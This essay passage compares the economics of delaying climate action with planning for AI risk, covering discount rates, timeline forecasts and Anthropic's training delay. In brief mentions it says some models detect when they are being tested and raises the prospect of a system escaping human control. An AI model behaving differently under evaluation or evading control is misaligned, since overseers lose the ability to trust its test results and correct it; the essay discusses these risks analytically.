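Whether waiting saves money depends on how much haste adds to the cost, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has to cut its emissions by 60 percentage points within 30 years, and money earns 5% a year. If every point costs the same, waiting 20 years and then cutting 6 points a year is 43% cheaper in today's money than cutting 2 points a year from the start. But fast cuts cost more per point, because firms have to scrap working equipment and train workers in a hurry. If the cost in each year rises with the square of that year's cut, waiting is 70% more expensive than cutting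 steadily.

Uncertainty about the target strengthens the case for a modest start. Suppose nobody will know for 20 years whether the cuts are necessary, and the odds that they are necessary are even. The table gives the cost of three plans under the square rule, in arbitrary units of today's money.

| Cuts in the first 20 years | Cost if all 60 points are needed | Cost if no cuts are needed | Average cost |
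|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 0 | 52 |
| 1 point a year | 59 | 12 | 36 |
| 2 points a year | 61 | 50 | 56 |

Cutting emissions at full speed from the start is slightly worse on average than waiting, because half the time it turns out to be unnecessary. Cutting at half that speed costs much less than either. Using a more realistic model, Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade similarly found that early cuts were well worth making if there was a significant chance that atmospheric carbon dioxide would have to stay below about twice its pre-industrial level.

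The history of solar power supports part of each argument. Wigley and his colleagues were right that clean technology would become cheaper. The cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2020. But much of that fall came from the mass production of solar panels, which Germany and other countries had subsidised while panels were still expensive. If every country had waited for the price to drop, it would have dropped much more slowly.

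### Stern, Nordhaus and damage a century away

In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for large, immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus, who had worked on the 1983 study, preferred a low carbon tax that would rise over time. Most of the difference came from their discount rates.

Both built their rates from the same formula:

discount rate = *δ* + *η* × *g*

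Here *δ* is the discount on later people's well-being because they live later, *g* is the yearly growth of income per person, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Stern used *δ* = 0.1%, *η* = 1 and *g* = 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4% a year. Nordhaus used *δ* = 1.5%, *η* = 2 and *g* of about 2%, which gives 5.5%. The table applies both rates to a trillion dollars of damage.

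| Damage happens in | Value today at 1.4% | Value today at 5.5% | Stern's value compared with Nordhaus's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | $846 billion | $526 billion | 1.6 times |
| 30 years | $659 billion | $201 billion | 3.3 times |
| 100 years | $249 billion | $4.7 billion | 53 times |

Preventing a trillion dollars of damage a century from now is worth almost $250 billion today at Stern's discount rate, but less than $5 billion at Nordhaus's. When Nordhaus tried a near-zero *δ* in his own model, the optimal carbon tax rose about tenfold.

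Stern defended his figure on ethical grounds. He saw no reason to value people less for being born later, apart from the small chance that humanity would die out first. Nordhaus replied that a discount rate should match the returns people earn and expect. If other investments pay 5.5%, a society that puts its money into climate projects paying 1.4% leaves its descendants poorer than they could have been.

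He also gave an example of where Stern's assumptions lead. Suppose scientists discover a flaw in the climate that will reduce the world's consumption by a constant 0.1%, starting in 2200 and continuing forever. Under Stern's assumptions, people today should be willing to give up about 56% of one year's consumption to remove it. Few would agree, particularly as people in 2200 will probably be much richer. But the example is about small losses to rich people, so it applies less strongly to deaths or to a catastrophe that leaves later generations poor.

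The economist Martin Weitzman thought Stern might be right to favour early action, but for a different reason: the worst outcomes are unlikely but so bad that avoiding them could be worth more than preventing the expected damage. People buy insurance for the same reason, without first settling on a discount rate. Economists have also moved closer to agreement on the rate. *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), a survey of about 200 economists by Drupp and colleagues, found a median long-term rate of 2%. At that rate, preventing the trillion dollars of damage a century away is worth $138 billion today.

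Present bias matters much less to this dispute. *Mitigating Climate Risk in a Present-Biased World* (Li, Wong and Zhao, 2026) compares how present bias and the long-run discount rate affect the best carbon tax. Making households more present-biased hardly changed the best tax, but even a small change in the long-run rate altered it drastically. Present bias can still explain why a government fails to introduce the tax.

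### What delay has cost

In *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), the US Council of Economic Advisers reviewed 16 modelling studies and concluded that each decade of delay raises the cost of reaching a given climate target by about 40% on average. If delay led the world to accept 3°C of warming instead of 2°C, the extra damage would be about 0.9% of global output every year. The same share of US output in 2014 was about $150 billion. These figures depend on the models' assumptions about future technology, and most modellers at the time underestimated how far the price of solar power would fall.

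The UN Environment Programme's estimates show more directly how a late start increases the work. In 2019 the programme calculated how fast emissions would have to fall by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, depending on when countries began. The 2026 edition uses a looser goal, under which warming could peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. This would require emissions to fall below 2025 levels by 18% by 2030, 45% by 2035 and 69% by 2040. The last three rows of the table give the yearly cuts calculated from the 2035 figure, assuming emissions stay level until countries begin.

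| Goal | Cuts begin in | Yearly cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 edition: stay within 1.5°C | 2010 | 3.3% |
| | 2020 | 7.6% |
| | 2025 | 15.5% |
| 2026 edition: return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 2026 | 5.8% |
| | 2028 | 7.2% |
| | 2031 | 11.3% |

Global carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5% in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy. Even with a prompt start, emissions must now fall by slightly more than that every year for a decade. The pledges from countries that submitted new ones, about two-thirds of the total, would reduce emissions by only 11–15% by 2035.

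The required cut for a start in the mid-2020s dropped from 15.5% to 5.8% because the goal changed. The Programme's "emissions gap" for 2035, the difference between what countries have pledged and what the 1.5°C goal requires, is now 16 billion tonnes a year. Measured against the previous edition's scenario, it would have been 25 billion. Most of that reduction came from giving up on staying below 1.5°C, so the smaller gap doesn't show that countries have made great progress.

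Delay also leaves work for later generations. Eco-Business reports that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. According to PBL, undoing that 0.1°C would require permanently removing about five years' worth of current carbon dioxide emissions from the air, and the methods for doing this are still expensive and uncertain.

### How distant climate change feels

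Researchers have often blamed slow progress on the psychological distance of climate change. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) tested this with a survey of about 1,800 people in Britain. People who felt climate change was closer were generally more concerned about it. But those who expected serious effects in poor countries were also readier to act, so distance does not always weaken the motive to act.

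A later review, *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change Is Overestimated* (2023) by van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, suggests that researchers exaggerated how distant climate change feels to people. Most people in opinion polls already saw it as happening now and affecting places near them. The review also found no consistent evidence that making climate change feel closer leads people to do more. The experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues on other subjects gave similarly mixed results.

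Public opinion counts against the idea that climate action has been delayed simply because people ignore risks beyond a certain date. If people mostly ignored climate change because it was decades away, they should have demanded much more action once they believed it had arrived. Some have, but many people who think it is already happening still oppose higher fuel prices, since believing a danger is present doesn't settle who should pay to address it.

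### The case against deadlines

Campaigners have also tried to create urgency with a date. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Many activists and journalists turned this into the slogan that the world had 12 years left to prevent catastrophe.

Asayama and colleagues (2019) criticised such messages in *Why Setting a Climate Deadline Is Dangerous*. The damage from warming increases gradually, and nothing in the climate system makes it jump in 2030. A deadline presents the outcome as success or failure, so people may give up when the date passes, or stop believing scientists if the world looks much the same afterwards. A sense of emergency could also help politicians adopt drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, that they would otherwise have to defend.

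Their case rests more on reasoning than on data, and deadlines probably do some good. School strikes for the climate spread around the world in the months after the IPCC's 2018 report, though the date was only one cause. The mere urgency effect, in which people choose a task because its time limit is short, also suggests that a date can get attention, but it does not show that the attention lasts for a decade.

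The loss of the 1.5°C limit is now a test of their prediction. In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme published a separate report on what happens above the limit. The research group Climate Analytics complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that the report hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. If people hear that the limit is lost without hearing what they can still do, they may conclude that further effort is pointless. In its October summary, the Programme instead stresses that every fraction of a degree matters, which is close to what Asayama and colleagues recommended. It is too early to know how the public will respond.

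### What carries over to AI

Responses to AI risk also have long lead times. Founding a research field or passing a major law takes years, though probably not the 50 years once expected for replacing fossil fuels. But the danger from AI may be much closer. Ord's median date for transformative AI was 12 years away when he published it. Nordhaus's date for doubled carbon dioxide was 87 years away in 1983, so governments that wasted a decade on climate change still had several left.

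Reducing either risk also benefits everyone, while only a few pay for it. In the model by Li and colleagues, companies left to themselves spend nothing on reducing emissions, because each would bear the whole cost of its own cuts and receive almost none of the benefit. An AI company that delays a product for safety work is in a similar position. It has somewhat more reason to be careful than a coal company, since a serious accident with its own system could ruin it, but it still has no reason to take into account most of the harm to other people.

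Those who would bear the costs of regulation have an incentive to organise against it. Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, before the governor vetoed it in 2024. In 2025, technology investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favour light regulation. The history of the Global Climate Coalition suggests that such groups will not stop when the evidence improves. After the IPCC detected a human influence on the climate, opponents of emissions cuts could still argue about cost and fairness. Stronger evidence that AI is dangerous may therefore change the argument for delay without ending it. Opponents who can no longer call the risk speculative could easily argue instead that China must act first.

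The comparison with climate change is weaker in other respects. Climate damage accumulates, so a late cut still helps, and a government that misses one target can aim for another. Some AI harms are similar, including job losses and many kinds of misuse, but a loss of control may not be. A safeguard that is ready a year after a system escapes human control could be useless. A deadline therefore describes this risk more accurately than it describes climate change, but nobody knows the date. The objection that Asayama and colleagues raised about credibility is also stronger here, because campaigners who name a year for AI catastrophe have a good chance of being wrong.

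Climate policy also has a measurable quantity to work with. Scientists have tracked carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, and governments can count their emissions in tonnes, set a target and see whether they met it. AI has no equivalent measure. Regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model, but the same amount produces more capable models as training methods improve. Scores on tests of dangerous behaviour are even less reliable, because some models detect when they are being tested.

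Climate negotiators have had decades to see which policies work. Under the Paris agreement, countries revise their plans every five years. On Ord's median forecast, that schedule would allow two revisions before transformative AI arrives. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which might leave no time for even one. Regulators would need to revise AI rules much more often to learn from experience in the same way.

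The long dispute over discount rates, by contrast, matters little for AI risk. Stern's and Nordhaus's rates give present values that differ by a factor of 53 for damage a century away, but only 1.6 for damage 12 years away. Uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all is far larger than a factor of 1.6.

The argument from inertia applies best to AI, although different things are slow to change. AI companies replace their chips every few years, while a power station may run for 40, so old equipment is a weaker reason to start early. But a government cannot hire a thousand experienced safety researchers in a month, and a new regulator needs time to learn how the systems work. As with rapid cuts in emissions, building this capacity in a hurry costs more and works less well. A modest start also makes sense under uncertainty, for the same reason that cutting 1 point a year did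 best in the invented example.

People who favour waiting can learn from the 1980s that a delay requires funding for the work that would make later action easier. The 1983 committee recommended research so that governments would have better options later, and Wigley and his colleagues assumed that someone would develop the cheaper technology. Those who want AI agents to do most of the alignment work make a similar assumption. Their plan depends on people first building reliable tests for the agents' work, so it is credible only if someone is funding those tests now.

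## Adjusting plans when forecasts move

Forecasts for advanced AI can move by years within a few months, and planners then have to decide whether to adjust. The AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*, has moved its dates later and then earlier again since April 2025. It explained its reasons each time, so its record shows what following such forecasts would have involved.

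### One group's forecasts, April 2025 to November 2026

The group forecasts several milestones. Full coding automation comes when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Full research automation comes when such a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

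Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described how AI might go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can easily be earlier than the median. Someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to 2030 considers 2027 the most likely year but doesn't reach a 50% chance until the end of 2030.

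The table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. The April 2025 coding date is for a slightly more demanding milestone, and the last two April 2026 dates are based on the group's reported shift of about a year and a half.

| Forecast made in | Full coding automation, Kokotajlo | Full coding automation, Lifland | Top-expert AI, Kokotajlo | Top-expert AI, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
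| April 2025 | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Around January 2026 | late 2029 | 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The move to later dates had little to do with AI slowing down. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model did. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug, so it overstated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Correcting this accounted for about two of the five years, and slower measured progress for only about seven months. Lifland's coding forecast moved by just two years because he had already allowed for mistakes in the old model.

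By April 2026, AI was improving at coding faster than the group had expected. METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had added two more ways to forecast coding automation, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident.

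Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised Lifland and colleagues. They worked out from it that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They now expect full research automation in 2027 and put the chance of top-expert AI before 2028 at 35–65%, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

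Suppose a planner had used Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI as the deadline for a measure that takes three years. The planner would have had almost no time to spare in April 2025, almost two years in January 2026, and almost none again that April. By November the deadline had moved to the end of 2027, so a planner who had postponed the work in January because there was plenty of time, and started it in November, would finish about two years late.

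Planners have reasons not to adjust fully to the latest forecast revision. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report studied the automation of AI research and doesn't show that AI could then quickly match experts in other fields, where data may be harder to collect. Mowshowitz puts the chance of full research automation in 2027 a little below 50%. He also thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November were catching up with evidence they could have used months earlier.

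### How newspapers reported the first revision

The December model changed the date for automating coding and gave no date for a catastrophe. The Irish Examiner's headline was *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, though the article did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. Even in the original scenario, AI kills everyone in only one of the two endings, and not until mid-2030.

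AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists further mistakes in the coverage. Several newspapers compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in a new one. For Kokotajlo's forecast of top-expert AI, that comparison would suggest a delay of almost four years, although his median had moved by only about two and a half. Some also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo, because the group's website displayed Lifland's settings by default. The group accepted some responsibility because it had not reported its old medians prominently.

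The year in AI 2027's title makes it easy for critics to treat the whole argument as refuted if AGI hasn't arrived by then. According to FutureSearch, in June 2025 Lifland gave AGI only a 15–20% chance of arriving by 2027. The Irish Examiner presented the revision of the forecast as one of several signs of doubt about whether AGI was close, so a reader could have taken a correction to a model as a reason to relax.

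The date had benefits too. Vice President Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in an interview, and its predictions, unlike a vague warning, were detailed enough for other people to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The headlines don't seem to have destroyed the group's standing, since its November forecast was among the most prominent responses to METR's report.

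### Keeping slow work going

An organisation can avoid stopping and restarting projects with long lead times by setting a minimum level of work on them and keeping to it whenever forecasts change. Opinion about timelines can shift in less time than it takes to train a researcher. Wiblin (2026) recalls that belief in short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that by the end of the year forecasts were longer than before those models came out. An organisation that closed its training programme that spring would have wanted to reopen it by winter, after its teachers had left.

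The objection is that a protected budget can keep supporting work that will no longer be ready in time. In the earlier example of 100 researchers who expected AI in either 5 or 15 years, the best plan put a third of their present time into the later problem. If the chance of early arrival rises from 20% to 60% and the chance of late arrival falls from 70% to 30%, the best plan puts none of their present time into the later problem. They can turn to it after five years if AI has not arrived.

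The answer is different for work that makes more work possible later. If an hour of recruiting and training now produces ten hours of later work, the team should still spend about a fifth of its time on it, even if AI has a 60% chance of arriving early. The minimum should therefore go mainly to training, recruitment and institutions that would be hard to rebuild. There is less reason to protect ordinary research on distant problems unless, as Nesov hopes, AI could continue it.

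### Agreeing in advance what would change the plan

People can also decide beforehand how they will respond to particular evidence. In December 2025, Kokotajlo listed what would change his forecast. For example, he would expect AGI sooner if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it no more than doubled. Such a list makes it harder to explain away unwelcome evidence afterwards, but it becomes a plan only when someone attaches actions to it. A company might promise to move a fifth of its researchers to safety work if outside evaluators find that AI has made its research 50% faster.

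A trigger can come too late, leaving less time before AI arrives than the measure needs. After METR's November report, for example, Lifland and colleagues used methods that put full research automation between February 2027 and mid-2028, about 3 to 19 months away. Deploying an existing alignment idea can take up to 18 months, and someone who needed that long and waited for the report before starting would finish in time only under the slowest of these forecasts. A law like the EU's AI Act, which took more than four years, would come too late under all of them.

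The evidence may also stop coming. Kokotajlo worried that METR would give up measuring task lengths by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether progress was steady or accelerating sharply.

An earlier trigger gives more time but causes more false alarms, which can be worth accepting. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm if it is ready in time. Starting it is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is above 10%, so a trigger is still useful when four out of five of its alarms are false. Even a trigger that is never wrong is useless if it comes a year too late. However, officials may stop responding after repeated false alarms.

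Planners can also do the slow work before the trigger. A legislature could pass a law and hire inspectors now, then wait for the evidence before deciding to halt a dangerous project. The money may be wasted, but this reduces the remaining lead time from years to days.

### Review dates and ranges

Fixed review dates keep a plan from changing with every headline and make people re-examine it when nobody has questioned it for a while. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter. Its second review was late because the staff were busy with other publications, and came out in mid-August as "Q2.5". The project published its November review after METR's report rather than waiting for the next quarter to end.

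A review schedule therefore needs an exception for important news, and the interval between reviews has to suit the work. If a measure has four months of slack, an annual review may come after the last useful starting date. Reviews may not reduce the uncertainty. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecast, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. Evidence for a later date spreads the probability over more years.

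Publishing a range instead of a single year, as Ord advises, makes revisions less embarrassing and gives planners more information. It also better reflects how fragile the models are. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of the 33 inputs to the AI Futures Project's model could move its forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

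But honest ranges are wide. In December 2025 Lifland gave full coding automation a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. A minister could easily conclude from this that nobody knows, and do nothing. Forecasters would help by giving the chance that it arrives by a date that matters for a decision, such as the end of a parliament or the day a new law would take effect. A range can also be too narrow, as the group discovered when an outcome it had given less than a 4% chance happened.

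Forecasters should also state their assumptions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Since then, its dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government that expects to slow AI down can't treat such a date as a simple prediction, and a successful slowdown would not prove the forecast wrong.

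### What a better forecast is worth

Improving forecasts takes time and money that could go to safety work. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the spending model he had built with Corlouer to estimate what better knowledge of timelines would be worth to a funder. He compared a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). The model measures success by the chance that AGI goes well, with slightly less weight on later years.

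A funder that moves from near-certainty in the medium timeline to near-certainty in the short one, and changes its spending to match, gains 40% on this measure. A funder that moves the other way gains 20%. If the new belief is right, a 10% chance of success would rise to 14% in the first case and 12% in the second.

The summary figures suggest that wrongly expecting a late arrival is the worse mistake. But in discussing his graphs, Cook says that the largest gains go to funders who are wrongly confident of an early arrival. He also based the inputs on his own guesses, so the estimates are better evidence that a large error is harmful than of which error is worse.

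Small revisions are worth much less. Cook found little or no gain when a funder's confidence in either timeline changed by less than 10 percentage points. In his figures, lowering confidence in the short timeline from 75% to 50% moves the combined median from 2028 to 2030, so a 10-point change would move it by about a year. A funder could reasonably ignore a revision of a few months. Donors were already spending too little for either timeline, so they did not need a better forecast to start spending more.

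### Six weeks of delay and two or three days gained

In November 2026, when many forecasters expected very capable AI soon, Anthropic made the costly decision to delay training its next model. Its chief executive had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slower progress, so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for at least six weeks, until January, while it improved the model's alignment and protection against theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

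A six-week training delay is a large sacrifice for Anthropic when, as Amodei says, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so many of the improvements its next model needs will still arrive on time.

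Amodei also announced a less dramatic step, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such waits would delay superintelligence. It uses the AI Futures Project's model, so its figures are not independent of Lifland's.

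| Step | Lifland: full research automation | Lifland: top-expert AI | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60–90 days) | about 2 months later | about 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

The 14-day wait gains several times as much time as the six-week delay because it applies to every new model and slows the process by which AI improves AI. These figures assume that developers keep to the wait throughout that process, which Anthropic has not promised to do. Even the 60-day wait gains far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. At the same ratio, gaining one year would require a wait of almost six months for every new model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026)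 compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

This criticism is fair if the aim is to postpone dangerous AI, but Anthropic gave a different reason for the training delay. If its security would have been inadequate in November and is adequate in January, the delay protects the next model even though it hardly changes when dangerous AI in general arrives. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work. That could shorten the lead time of its safeguards, which would increase slack just as a later arrival of dangerous AI would.

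So a company can feel great urgency, and give up a lot because of it, without gaining much time. How much Anthropic gives up depends on what its competitors do during the six weeks, and how much time is gained depends on whether AI research slows down, at Anthropic and elsewhere. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. An agreement could gain far more time than any one company's delay, but it takes much longer to arrange, so governments that may want one in 2028 need to be negotiating already.
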